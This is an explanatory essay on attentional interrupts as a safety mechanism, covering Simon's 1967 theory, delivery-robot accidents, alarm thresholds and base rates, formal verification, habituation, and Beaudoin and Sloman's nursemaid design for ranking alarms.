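# Attentional interrupts as a safety mechanism in AI systems

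## What an attentional interrupt is and what a safety guarantee would require

An attentional interrupt is a signal that suspends what an intelligent system is doing and redirects its processing to a new input. Herbert Simon set out the idea in 1967, and engineers and AI researchers have since looked to it as a way to keep machines from hurting people. For example, a delivery robot travelling along a pavement may use most of its computing to plan its route, including which crossing to take and whether the next kerb has a ramp. If a child steps out in front of it, an attentional interrupt would suspend that planning and redirect the robot's processing to the child.

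If the robot finished its route calculation before dealing with the child, it would hit her. So a second process, the noticing process, has to run alongside the planner and check the camera and sonar readings for anything that might need a response. Its output is rarely certain and is usually a score, such as a probability of 0.3 that the shape ahead is a person. The designers set a threshold, and when the score passes it, the noticing process sends the interrupt. Route planning stops, and control passes to a response program, which in this case applies the brakes. Once the child has moved on, the robot can resume its old task only if it kept a record of where it was and checks that the old plan still makes sense.

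*Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a book chapter on the computational side of suffering, works through nearly the same case, with a car heading toward a robot walking home. The chapter gives two reasons for building a machine this way. First, an agent must commit to one plan to get anything done, but it must not stick to that plan regardless of what happens. Second, planning is slow, so the system should have its emergency responses prepared in advance. Trial and error is a poor way to acquire them because an agent can't use what it learns from a lethal mistake. Whether a detected threat triggers an interrupt depends on its importance (how much is lost if the response fails or never comes) and its urgency (how little time is left before a response would come too late).

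Attentional interrupts have little to do with "attention" in a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers compute how much each piece of the input should contribute to the processing of every other piece. They do this for every input, without suspending anything. A language model can therefore give heavy attention weight to the words "the building is on fire" and still continue filling in a spreadsheet.

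A stop button is also different because it relies on a person to notice the problem. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026) describes an accident at a technology fair in Shenzhen in November 2016, when a staff member pressed a robot's forward key instead of the reverse key. The robot drove into a glass stand, and the falling glass cut a visitor's ankle. According to the manufacturer, the robot's face cover was open, which had switched off its obstacle sensors, and the operator did not then press stop in time. With the sensors off, stopping the robot depended on the operator, who had just pressed the wrong key, noticing the danger.

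### Threats to the machine and threats to people

A delivery robot has many reasons to interrupt itself that have nothing to do with anyone's safety, such as a kerb that could tip it over or a puddle deep enough to reach its battery. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* starts its account of interrupts from pain, an alarm about damage to the organism, and recommends similar reflexes for robots so that an expensive machine does not wreck itself on its first day. Pain and fear protect the animal that has them, so a robot built with faithful copies of them would protect itself.

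An alarm that responds only to expected damage to the robot sometimes protects people too, since a robot that avoids hitting a bus also avoids jolting its passengers. But a small child is soft and light, so a collision may injure her without damaging the robot, and the alarm would not go off. The alarm could even make things worse if it caused the robot to swerve away from a cyclist and into a pedestrian.

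Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that security, strictly, concerns what the environment does to the system, and dependability concerns what the system does to its environment. They treat the two together, which suits their purpose, but it is useful to separate them when discussing interrupts because the same mechanism can do well at one and badly at the other.

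### What has to go right

For the child to be safe, the noticing process must detect her, the interrupt must come while there is still room to brake, and the response must be correct.

An accident in Tallinn on 26 October 2026 involved the first two. A delivery robot entered a crossing on a red light, in front of a city bus. According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, the robot's maker, Starship Technologies, said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, and that its light sensor had not worked properly. This was a miss, meaning a threat that raises no interrupt. The bus driver did notice the robot and braked at once, according to Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026), but the distance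 was too short and the bus hit it.

Stopping is usually the right response, but not everywhere. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, point out that a robot can stop where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. Resuming the old task can also go wrong. 이 (2026), in *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절” 자전거 타다 추락한 30대 美남성, 소송 예고*, reports that a cyclist in Jersey City says a delivery robot cut in front of him in October 2025, leaving him with concussion and a broken collarbone. The article also reports that the robot then tried to leave and finish its delivery, and bystanders had to block it with their legs.

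Suppose each of the three steps works 95% of the time and they fail independently. All three then work with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so about one child in seven is not protected. For the whole chain to work 99.9% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.97% of the time. Independence matters less than one might expect, since the chain succeeds 85% of the time if the failures never coincide and 95% if they always do.

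If a designer adds a second noticing process as insurance, its value depends heavily on whether the two processes fail independently. Two detectors that each miss 5% of children will both miss only 0.25% of them if their failures are independent, but still 5% if darkness causes both to miss the same children. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to verify independence and no strong reason to believe in it, since some scenes are simply hard to interpret.

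The three steps also have to keep working after the system has learned from experience, and when someone is trying to defeat them. A robot trained to deliver quickly loses reward every time it stops, so training could weaken the behaviour that protects the child. Attackers can also target the noticing process. Bloomfield and Rushby describe small images that cause an image classifier to misread a traffic sign when stuck on it, and they add that methods for guaranteeing resistance to such attacks have so far worked only on fairly simple systems. A detection rate measured on ordinary streets therefore doesn't show how well the system would perform when an adversary chooses the input.

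### Where to set the threshold

A noticing process can also raise a false alarm, which is an interrupt when there is no threat. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and decision theory gives a rule for where to set it.

Let p be the probability that there is a threat, C the cost of a needless stop and L the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the robot stops, its expected cost is (1 − p)C, because the stop is wasted only when nothing was there. If it drives on, the expected cost is pL. Stopping is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than pL, which rearranges to

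p > C/(C + L).

Elkan derived the general version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), and Ling and Sheng give this simple form in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (2008). With C = 1 and L = 999, the threshold is 0.001, so the robot should brake for anything with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a child in its path. Most of what it brakes for will be harmless, such as carrier bags and shadows.

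The answer depends on whose losses L includes. If the operator counts only repairs to the robot, L might be 9, which raises the threshold to 0.1. The robot would then keep driving towards a shape with a 0.05 probability of being a child, even though the threshold was calculated correctly, because L leaves out the harm to the child.

Elkan also warns against assigning a cost of zero to correct decisions out of habit. His example is a bank that enters a cost of zero for refusing a bad borrower and one for refusing a good borrower, although the cash flow from a refusal is the same in both cases. Treating correct braking as harmless would be a similar mistake. When the Tallinn bus braked, standing passengers fell and up to nine people were hurt, even though the transport company holds that the driver reacted correctly and prevented something worse. If a stop does harm C whether or not the threat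 is real, the threshold becomes C/L. This barely changes the threshold for the delivery robot (1/999 instead of 1/1000), but for a bus in which hard braking does half as much harm as the collision, the threshold rises from one third under the simple rule to one half.

The rule also needs trustworthy probabilities, and Ling and Sheng note that some classifiers cannot produce them. Small errors matter near a threshold of 0.001. For example, a system that reports 0.0005 when the true probability is 0.002 will drive on when it should stop.

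When threats are rare, most alarms can also be false even if the noticing process is accurate. Suppose one input in 10,000 is a threat, and the process catches 99% of threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs. In a million inputs, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats and raise false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs, or about 100 false alarms for every true one. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the same figures for a medical test, then turns to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He assumes a million log entries a day, twenty of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all twenty would then need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

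Under the threshold rule, the robot should still stop at every alarm. An alarm means a probability of about 0.01 that a child is there, which is ten times the threshold, and a hundred needless stops with a loss of 1 each add up to less than one miss with a loss of 999. But the rule ignores how people behave around such a machine. A robot that assessed ten camera frames a second at this false alarm rate would stop, on average, every ten seconds. Its owner would soon turn to suppression, which means deliberately delaying or blocking interrupts, and any suppressed alarm might be a true one. Axelsson thought that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would quickly learn to ignore all of them. He added that people in the security trade had long known that the best time to get round an alarm system is during the day, when the staff are used to it going off.

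### What a guarantee is

이 reports that Avride, which makes the Jersey City robot, says on its website that the robot stops immediately when an unexpected object appears and never collides with people or obstacles. A useful safety guarantee claims only that a specified harm will not occur, or will occur at no more than a stated rate, if stated assumptions hold. If a claim that a robot never collides comes with no assumptions, an engineer has nothing to check.

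One way to support such a claim is to count past successes. After the Tallinn crash, Starship's Pepe Aaviksoo said that the company's robots had passed that same crossing successfully more than 4,000 times and had covered 24 million kilometres overall, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026). Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failure, the chance of another n hours without failure is about even. By the same reasoning, 4,000 successful crossings support roughly even odds on the next 4,000. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support the standard that commercial aircraft have to meet, about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers get round this by examining the design as well. If they are 95% confident beforehand that a system contains no faults, n hours without failure support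 a forecast of about 10n more. All such forecasts assume that future conditions, including details such as billboards, will resemble past ones.

The other way is proof. Mitsch and colleagues wrote a mathematical model of a ground robot and its surroundings and used a theorem prover to show that a controller of a certain kind never touches an obstacle while the robot is moving. They call this passive safety. The controller may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is further away than

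v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)),

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration, V the obstacle's top speed and ε the longest time between two control decisions. Otherwise it must fall back on a choice already shown to be safe, such as braking. Put in a robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 and accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, with a decision every tenth of a second and a child who runs at no more than 3 metres per second. The required distance comes to about 4.8 metres, and 3 of those are ground the child could cover while the robot brakes from its current speed.

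The proof covers every possible run of the model, which no amount of test driving could do, but it applies only to the model. If the child runs faster than V, or wet leaves cut the braking power below b, the child may be hurt even though the theorem remains true. Mitsch and colleagues say that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic. They also prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot leaves moving obstacles enough room to stop. That proof needs further assumptions about how hard the obstacles can brake and how quickly they react.

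The guarantee depends most on the assumption that the robot has the obstacle's position right. Designers can avoid this issue for some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a conventional navigation system can track a drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can override the AI at the boundary of the permitted zone. This is a backup controller, a simple, checked controller that takes over when the main one is about to leave the set of safe states, and it involves no machine learning. But a navigation system doesn't show a child on a pavement. The robot could brake for anything that a plain distance sensor detects, but carrier bags would then cause false alarms. Or it could use machine learning to tell children from bags, but then the guarantee would depend on a component that Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody yet knows how to assure.

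## Herbert Simon's interrupt system of 1967

Simon came to the interrupt through psychology, as one of several researchers who wrote computer programs to imitate human problem solving. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had objected in 1963 that people do not think the way such programs run. He argued that people develop, that their thinking is bound up with emotion, and that almost everything they do serves several motives at once. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) answered the objections about emotion and motives and left development for another paper. He described his subject as "the behavior of humans, not the capabilities of computers", so he was not making claims about the safety of machines.

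### Why a queue is not enough

Simon assumed that the mind is basically a serial processor, which can do only a few things in any tenth of a second. It organises its work as programs within programs. His example is a walk to the 1400 block of a street. The main program calls a smaller one for walking a block and another for crossing an intersection, and repeats them until the walker arrives. While the main program runs, every step serves its goal.

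Such a processor can still serve many goals without anything like emotion. It can put them in a queue, so that a new goal waits until the current program ends. In Simon's design, a program ends when the processor reaches the goal, gets a good enough result, runs out of time, or fails with every method it has. Needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, can have fixed slots in a timetable.

But a queue works only if the goals together take up a small part of the available time and each goal arises well before the organism's survival depends on it. Hunger can meet the second condition because the body stores food, so an animal can get hungry long before it starves. A pedestrian's need to avoid an oncoming car does not meet it, because the pedestrian must act immediately.

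Suppose a processor must deal with a threat within 5 seconds, and the response takes 2. If the threat appears just as the processor starts a 30-second task, a response queued until the task ends would start at 30 seconds and finish at 32. Even if the task were half as long, the response would finish at 17 seconds. With the 30-second task, a queued response would meet the deadline only if the threat appeared in the last 3 seconds, a one-in-ten chance if it appears at a random moment during the task.

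Now let the processor check for threats every 0.5 seconds, and let it need 0.3 seconds to classify what it finds and 0.2 to switch programs. At worst the threat appears just after a check. The processor notices it at 0.5 seconds, has classified it by 0.8, starts the response at 1.0 and finishes at 3.0, with 2 seconds to spare. In general the response is in time if

c + k + s + r ≤ D,

where c is the interval between checks, k the time to classify, s the time to switch, r the length of the response and D the deadline. The length of the interrupted task has dropped out of the calculation. With these figures the checks could even be 2.5 seconds apart. However, the four times have to be maximums rather than averages. If a confusing scene once takes 2.5 seconds to classify, the response finishes at 5.2 seconds, which is too late. The formula also takes for granted that the classification is correct.

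### What can interrupt

Simon set two requirements for an interrupt system. The noticing process must run continuously, or almost continuously, either in parallel with the main task or on a single processor that switches rapidly between the two. It must also be able to set the current program aside, after which the system may resume or abandon that program. Simon pointed out that simple versions already existed, such as EPAM, a program that simulated rote learning. EPAM monitored a memory drum (a device that shows syllables one after another) and could interrupt its learning when a new syllable appeared.

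He then identified three kinds of need that cannot wait. Some come from the surroundings, as when a loud noise or sudden movement warns of danger. Others come from the body, usually when it is about to run out of something. Memory can also produce them, as when a thought sets off anxiety even though nothing in view would cause it.

Simon expected people to notice outside events more readily if they were both intense and unexpected. Neuroscientists have since developed the part about surprise. Zhao, Chait and colleagues (2019), in *Pupil-linked phasic arousal evoked by violation but not emergence of regularity*, describe a prominent theory that the brain monitors for events that depart sharply from its predictions and uses the chemical norepinephrine as the interrupt signal. They found a burst of arousal when a rapid sequence of sounds broke a regular pattern, but not when a pattern emerged.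 Intensity and surprise are only rough signs of danger, because a harmless event such as a slammed door can have both, while a dangerous one such as a car rolling quietly backwards down a drive may have neither.

Simon proposed drive thresholds for bodily needs. The level of a drive rises with hours of deprivation, and it generally rises faster when the body's store is smaller, so thirst rises faster than hunger. When the level reaches a threshold, the need becomes urgent and interrupts whatever the organism is doing. The right threshold depends on how long the organism will take to meet the need. If an animal can last 48 hours without water and may need 12 to find some, thirst has to interrupt it by hour 36. If the nearest water is now 20 hours away, an interrupt at hour 36 comes 8 hours too late.

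A threshold of this kind determines when a need can no longer wait, but not which of two needs should come first when both become urgent together. Simon wrote of real-time needs "of high priority" without explaining how the system would work out the priority of each. A thirsty animal that smells smoke on its way to the river, for example, needs a way to rank thirst against danger. Aaron Sloman later took up this problem in his work on insistence and filtering.

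### How experience changes the alarm

Stimuli can gain the power to interrupt as people form new associations, and they can also lose it. To illustrate the loss, Simon describes an unskilled cyclist who keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but who with practice can talk and ride without interruption. He attributed this to a change in her main program, from holding a conversation to holding a conversation while keeping her balance. Her responses also improve. A beginner who wobbles tends to overcorrect, which causes another wobble and another interruption, while an experienced rider makes a small adjustment and continues.

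The cyclist can do without the interruption because she now handles the road as part of her main task. Habituation is more worrying because the response to a repeated stimulus can fade without anything replacing it. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* lists its standard properties. Habituation is faster when the stimulus is frequent and slower when it is intense. The response recovers after a pause, and a novel stimulus can bring it back. Habituation also carries over to stimuli that share features with the familiar one. A robot habituated by hundreds of white carrier bags might respond less to a child in a white coat.

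Low blood sugar normally causes symptoms that prompt people with type 1 diabetes to eat, but some of them stop getting this warning even though the danger may not have changed. *Impaired hypoglycaemia awareness in type 1 diabetes* compares this with habituation, since repeated episodes weaken the hormonal response, the symptoms, the anxiety and the drive to eat. The resemblance does not prove that habituation is the cause, but it does show that the body can lose an alarm through repetition while it still needs it.

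Simon also wrote that if a person is interrupted and still does not meet the need in time, the painful result may make the next response hastier and worse. He added that the classic methods of producing neurosis in the laboratory place excessive real-time demands on the organism. In the earlier example, someone who was once too slow might skip the 0.3 seconds of classification next time and swerve at the first glimpse of anything. That would save a little time but cause more false alarms and more wrong responses. A system that learns from its own near misses may therefore not become safer.

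### When the alarm keeps sounding

Simon followed the psychologist Donald Hebb in holding that emotional stimuli interrupt behaviour more often than they disrupt it. He made an exception for stimuli that are both intense and persistent. These can keep interrupting the response program they triggered, which prevents the organism from responding in an organised way.

This can happen with the 5-second threat if one processor does everything and so spends half a second classifying and switching after each alarm. If the threat sets off the alarm again at every third check, the response gets only one second at a time. A response that resumes where it left off still finishes, at 3.5 seconds, but one that must restart each time never finishes, because it needs 2 uninterrupted seconds. If the alarm goes off at every check, classifying and switching take up all the processor's time and the response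 never starts.

One solution is to let the response continue while the alarm suspends all other work. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) builds such a rule into a mathematical model called the Conscious Turing Machine. The machine has many processors working at once and broadcasts one piece of information at a time to all of them. If the intensity assigned to a piece reaches a fixed number L, every processor must put its current work on a stack (a store for suspended tasks) and attend to the interrupt. While such broadcasts continue, a processor may return to its work only if it estimates that the work could help deal with the interrupt.

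Under this rule, a braking program could keep running during a continuous alarm. But how well the rule prevents repeated interruption depends on how accurately each processor classifies its own work as relevant or irrelevant to the emergency. An error would stop the braking program or let a route planner keep running.

### Hyvärinen's case for alarms beyond control

*Painful intelligence* (Hyvärinen, 2024) uses AI to explain human suffering, and its chapter *Emotions and desires as interrupts* restates Simon's theory. In this account, emotions differ from ordinary information processing in their power to interrupt. A person can see a car coming without any emotion, but fear makes her stop thinking about dinner. Hyvärinen also treats pain and strong desire as interrupts, so a favourite chocolate bar on a supermarket shelf can take over a shopper's planning much as a threat can. He suggests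 that an agent with complete information and unlimited computing power might need no emotions.

He goes further than Simon on control. He argues that interrupts have to be largely outside conscious control because conscious thought is very often what they need to interrupt. If people could turn their fear down until it stopped bothering them, it would be as useless as a fire alarm disconnected because of the noise.

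This arrangement has several drawbacks for people. They feel afraid when fear doesn't help them, and they are distracted from work they enjoy. Interrupts also favor short-term concerns, so they can break off a good plan whose benefits are far off. Evolution shaped them to help people pass on their genes, not to make life pleasant. It also did so in surroundings unlike a modern city, where people still fear snakes more readily than cars. An overwhelming interrupt such as severe pain can leave a person unable to think about anything else, even how to end the pain, which resembles Simon's case of the persistent stimulus.

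As with the delivery robot's threshold, the right setting depends on whose losses count, so better tuning would not remove these losses for everyone. Hyvärinen concludes that no alarm system is best for everybody.

### Irresistible, or only hard to ignore?

Hyvärinen's argument shows that the process being interrupted should not be able to block the alarm in advance, which is a weaker claim than his description of interrupts as "largely irresistible". If a delivery robot's route planner could decide whether to receive an alert about a child in the road, it would have to decide before it knew about the child. The argument does not show that the robot must always act on the alert once it arrives. Similarly, people in a building cannot help hearing a fire alarm, but a warden can check the cause and reset the alarm if it was only burnt toast.

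The best support for an alarm that people cannot switch off comes from patients who have lost the ability to feel pain. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* recounts the work of Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy patients and took part in a long effort to build an artificial substitute for pain. Computerised gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of damage. The patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on brought an immediate benefit. When the researchers added electric shocks, Brand saw patients switch the device off, do the dangerous task and switch it on again. This is a second-hand account without numbers, but the failure is the one we would expect from Hyvärinen's argument.

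The same essay points out that people push through natural pain all the time. They go to the gym, hold still for a vaccination and, in the extreme case, saw off a trapped hand to save their lives. Pain discourages such choices but doesn't prevent them. Research on attention to pain is consistent with this. According to *Phasic and Tonic Pain Differentially Impact the Interruptive Function of Pain*, how far pain disrupts a task depends on the pain's intensity, novelty, predictability and perceived threat, and on the task's difficulty. Pinto, Van Damme and colleagues (2023), in *Modulation of attention to pain by goal-directed action*, cite earlier findings that people attend less to pain while pursuing an unrelated mental goal. Simon similarly predicted that a hungrier rat would be less sensitive to interruption, and so would learn less about where in a maze it would get a shock.

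Simon also named sudden motion as a cause of interruption, and it allows a sharper test. In *Avoidance of capture by motion onset*, Nair, Ma and Abrams (2026) showed 24 students a ring of six shapes and asked them to find the one that differed from the rest. On half the trials, one of the other shapes began to rotate. The students knew that the rotating shape was never the right one, but it still slowed their average response from 998 to 1,057 milliseconds. In a second experiment, another 24 students looked for a circle among four different shapes, and the rotation made no reliable difference (560 milliseconds with it, 557 without). In a third experiment, letters flashed on the shapes, and people reported the letter on a rotating shape no more often than the letters on still ones. So people could ignore the same sudden movement in one search task but not in the other.

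Psychologists still disagree about why the task matters. Some think the brain actively suppresses the distraction. Theeuwes (2023), in *The Attentional Capture Debate*, argues instead that a difficult search makes people narrow their attention to a small area, so they miss striking signals outside it. If so, people would be most likely to miss an interrupt when their work was hardest. Nair and colleagues raise habituation as another possible explanation, since their shapes rotated on half of all trials. Alarms do seem to work better when they are rare. *Novel tests of capture by irrelevant abrupt onsets* reports that objects which appear suddenly can capture attention regardless of what people are looking for, provided this happens rarely. People can reduce their involuntary eye movements towards such objects but cannot eliminate them.

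These experiments used harmless shapes on a screen, and a real threat may well be harder to ignore. But they count against the idea that an interrupt works only if nobody can ever resist it. An alarm that nobody could resist would also have serious faults. In chronic pain, the interruptions continue after the original danger has passed, and according to *The impact of pain on memory*, they may contribute to the memory problems that patients often report. A machine that could never set an alarm aside might never stop braking because of a dirty camera lens. Hyvärinen's argument is better read as a rule about who may silence the alarm. The process that benefits from continuing should not be able to silence it, but a separate check with access to more evidence might.

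### Whose survival the theory explains

Simon set out to explain how an organism with many needs survives among threats it can't predict. He called other people the most active and most consequential part of a person's environment, which is why social life is so full of interruptions. In one of his examples, a salesman finds customers less stressful once he has enough experience to predict how they will respond. The customer's reactions matter in this example because they affect the salesman's goals, and Simon doesn't claim that the interrupt protects the customer.

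The mechanism can also protect others. When a parent drops a phone to catch a falling toddler, the interrupt serves the toddler, and the 5-second deadline is calculated the same way whether the threat is to the parent or the child. But someone has to include the child's danger among the urgent needs. A robot built with only Simon's bodily drives would have a threshold for a low battery but none for a child in its path. This gap matters for later proposals to give machines a form of fear.

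## The attention filter and the robot nursemaid: how to rank alarms

Simon left open how a system should rank two needs that become urgent together. The problem doesn't arise for a machine that faces only one kind of danger. For example, CROS, a program that Sanborn and Hendler described in 1988, crossed a simulated four-lane road. Its collision monitors fired only when they predicted that a car might hit the program, and avoiding the car then took priority over getting across.

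The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his student Luc Beaudoin considered a harder case, in which a machine has many goals, several things can go wrong at once, and it can't think about all of them. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) sets out a design for such a machine. The main difficulty is that deciding whether an alarm deserves thought itself takes thought. If 20 alarms arrive each minute and each takes 4 seconds to assess properly, the machine has 80 seconds of work per minute, so it would keep falling further behind and have no time to respond to anything.

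### A quick judgement before a careful one

Beaudoin and Sloman proposed judging every alarm quickly and crudely, then thinking carefully only about the ones that pass. A noticing process detects a problem and generates a goal, such as moving a baby away from a ditch. The system gives this goal an insistence value, a fast and fallible estimate of its importance and urgency. An attention filter compares the value with a threshold, and if the value is too low, the system does not consider the goal further.

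If each quick judgement takes 0.05 seconds, judging the 20 alarms takes one second per minute. If five pass the filter, assessing them takes another 20 seconds, which leaves 39 seconds for planning and acting.

The threshold for an interrupt rises when the system is working on something important and urgent, because interrupting it then does more harm. The delivery robot could stop for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision because a needless stop did little harm. If stopping meant abandoning a rescue worth half as much as avoiding the collision, then by the same reasoning the threshold would rise to one in two.

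A goal that passes the filter gets a proper assessment of its importance, its urgency, what it would take to achieve and whether now is an easy time to achieve it. Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish two kinds of urgency. Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late. At 4:45, for example, someone catching the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes. Gradual urgency describes losses that build up with delay, as when a student loses five points for each day an essay is late. Urgency doesn't always rise with time, since the best time to plant seeds recurs each year.

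Assessing and planning compete for the same limited capacity, so the system also has to decide which piece of thinking to do next. Beaudoin and Sloman call this deliberation scheduling. The scheduler can cut an assessment short, for example when the time spent estimating how long a plan will take would be better spent planning. It can also suspend a half-made plan when a more pressing goal arrives. The system may pursue, postpone or reject a goal, and in an emergency it may send out the first few commands of an unfinished plan.

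### The nursery

Beaudoin and Sloman wanted to test the design in a simulated nursery, a scenario Sloman first described in 1986. The babies are small mobile robots that wander between areas separated by fences and walls and bounded by ditches. The nursemaid is an immobile machine outside the nursery. It sees and acts through robot nannies, which can carry babies and follow instructions but have little intelligence.

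When a nanny detects a problem, it sends the nursemaid a signal with an intensity, which serves as the basis for insistence. The nursemaid can also send signals to itself about problems that no single nanny could detect, such as a missing baby. Simple rules set the intensities:

| Problem | What determines the intensity | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Baby close to a ditch | Rises as the distance falls | Carry it to the middle of the area |
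| Baby or nanny low on charge | Rises as the charge falls | Take it to the recharge point |
| Injured baby | Number of injuries and number of babies nearby | Take it to the infirmary |
| Baby that hits others | Number of babies in the area | Isolate it |
| Overcrowded area | Number of babies in the area | Spread the babies out |
| Missing baby | Time since the last report, and the baby's age | Search for it |
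| Dead robot | Fixed and high | Remove it from the nursery |

The problems affect one another. Overcrowding makes babies hit each other, and a dead baby raises the risk of illness in its section of the nursery. The nursemaid's responses can also cause problems. Taking a baby to the recharge point adds to the crowd there, and the infirmary works more slowly once it holds more than three babies.

In Beaudoin and Sloman's worked example, the nursemaid has two signals to deal with, one for an overcrowded area (intensity 3) and one for a baby elsewhere that is low on charge (intensity 4). It first has a nanny move a baby out of the overcrowded area. While it is considering the low battery, it notices that an older baby has disappeared from view, which produces a signal of intensity 5 and interrupts it. The nursemaid asks every nanny to report what it can see and sets itself a reminder to send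 out a search if the baby doesn't turn up. It then returns to the low battery, sends that baby to be recharged, and has another baby moved away from the recharge area to make room. Meanwhile, it pays no attention to a second baby that is also running low.

A separate rule sets each alarm's intensity, and nothing ensures that a 4 for a low battery is as serious as a 4 for a nearby ditch. If the designer sets the battery scale too low, babies will run out of power while the nursemaid deals with minor overcrowding, even if the filter works as intended.

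The nursemaid also differs from the organism in Simon's theory because it is in no danger itself, and its alarms are about dangers to others. Beaudoin and Sloman specify that, other things being equal, it prefers older, faster and healthier babies. If two babies were in equal danger and it could save only one, it would leave the younger or sicker one. Designers of a real system would have to make similar choices, and could easily make them without noticing, through a rule such as the one that ties the intensity of a missing-baby signal to the baby's age.

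The 1991 proposal reported no test results because Beaudoin was still writing the program. *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (Norman, 1997) describes his later version of the nursemaid, which watched the nursery through a single movable eye. The eye could look into only one room at a time, so the nursemaid's information about the other rooms became steadily more out of date. In *MINDER1* (1997), Wright and Sloman then built a partial version of the architecture for an agent in a simulated, changing world. Their main finding was that a state resembling emotional disturbance could arise from the interaction of the agent's parts. This is evidence about how such systems behave, but not about how often a filter would let a baby fall into a ditch.

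### Why urgency and importance are both needed

Suppose the nursemaid has two jobs and can do only one at a time. Job A is minor, takes 8 seconds and is due in 10. Job B is serious and takes 6 seconds.

If B is due in 15 seconds, the nursemaid should start with A. It finishes A at 8 seconds and B at 14, so both are on time. If it started with B because B matters more, it would finish A at 14 seconds, 4 seconds late, and would gain nothing.

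If B is due in 12 seconds, the nursemaid can't complete both jobs in time, because together they take 14 seconds. If it takes the earliest deadline first, it completes A, the minor job, and finishes B, the serious one, 2 seconds late. In this case it should start with B and give up A.

The first result follows from a general theorem in scheduling theory. If one processor can switch between jobs without losing time, and some schedule meets every deadline, then always working on the job with the earliest deadline also meets every deadline. The proof starts with a schedule that works and swaps two neighbouring jobs if the one with the later deadline goes first. The job with the earlier deadline now finishes sooner. The job with the later deadline now finishes when the other one used to, which was before the earlier of the two deadlines, so it is also on time. Repeating these swaps puts all the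 jobs in order of deadline without making any of them late.

The theorem's guarantee no longer holds when there is too much work to meet every deadline. Suppose four jobs each take 5 seconds and are due at 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds, leaving no spare time. If a trivial one-second job arrives at the start, due at 4 seconds, the earliest-deadline rule takes it first. If the system then works through the rest in order, all four original jobs finish one second late. They would all have finished on time if the system had ignored the trivial job.

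Combining urgency and importance into a single score for each job can't solve this problem in general, as a third job shows. In the version where B is due in 15 seconds, A has to come before B. If we add a job C that is as serious as B, takes 2 seconds and is also due in 15, the three jobs need 16 seconds, so one will be late, and it should be A. But if A stays ahead of B, either B or C will be late wherever C is placed. The correct order of A and B therefore depends on C, which a score calculated for each job separately can't reflect.

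Insistence is a score of this kind. The system can use it to select goals for a closer look, but a separate step has to check whether there is time for all of them. If there is, the earliest-deadline rule is safe. Otherwise, the system has to choose which goals to sacrifice, and this is hard for three reasons.

Norman notes that finding the best combination of goals to attend to is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of goals grows. The system must also choose without information about what will happen next. It may drop a job to take on a more valuable one, and then face a third that it could have combined with the first. In the early 1990s, Sanjoy Baruah, Gilad Koren and colleagues studied the case where a job has value only if it finishes on time, and that value is proportional to the job's length. They proved that no scheduling rule without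 advance knowledge of the jobs can guarantee more than a quarter of the value achievable with perfect foresight.

The third difficulty is that importance may not form a single scale. Beaudoin and Sloman give the example of a person choosing between a goal that serves their health and one that serves their friendships. They argue that the two values may have no common measure, and that people's preferences are too inconsistent to rank all their goals. Even if that is true of people, a machine that can save only one of two children must still do something. If its designers don't specify how to compare the losses, its choice will depend on some accident of the program, such as which signal arrived first.

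### Norman's alarms

Timothy Norman worked on the same problem at University College London. In *Alarms*, Norman and Long attach an alarm to each goal. An agent often learns of a goal long before it should act on it, so the alarm stays quiet at first. Its intensity then rises at a constant rate, peaking at the last moment when the agent could start and still finish on time, which is the deadline minus the job's likely duration. The agent considers the goal when the alarm reaches a threshold common to all its goals.

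Importance sets the maximum height of the alarm. Norman and Long illustrate this with a heroine, Nell, who is tied to a railway track while her rescuer, Dudley, is getting hungry. It is lunchtime and the train is near, so both alarms are close to their maximum, but the maximum for saving Nell is much higher. Suppose both alarms rise steadily from zero and peak after 10 minutes, at 10 for Nell and 1 for lunch. With a threshold of 0.5, Dudley thinks about Nell after half a minute and about lunch after five minutes. Raising the threshold to 2 means he thinks about Nell after two minutes and never about lunch.

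Norman and Long also adjust the alarms for the agent's existing commitments. If those commitments will take another 8 seconds, the agent uses the level each alarm will have reached 8 seconds from now. This takes account of some of the information that scoring each job separately leaves out. In the example with A and B, suppose the nursemaid has committed itself to A. If B is due in 15 seconds, it must start by second 9, so its alarm is still below its maximum at second 8. If B is due in 12 seconds, it must start by second 6, so its alarm is already at its maximum by second 8 and the nursemaid has reason to reconsider A.

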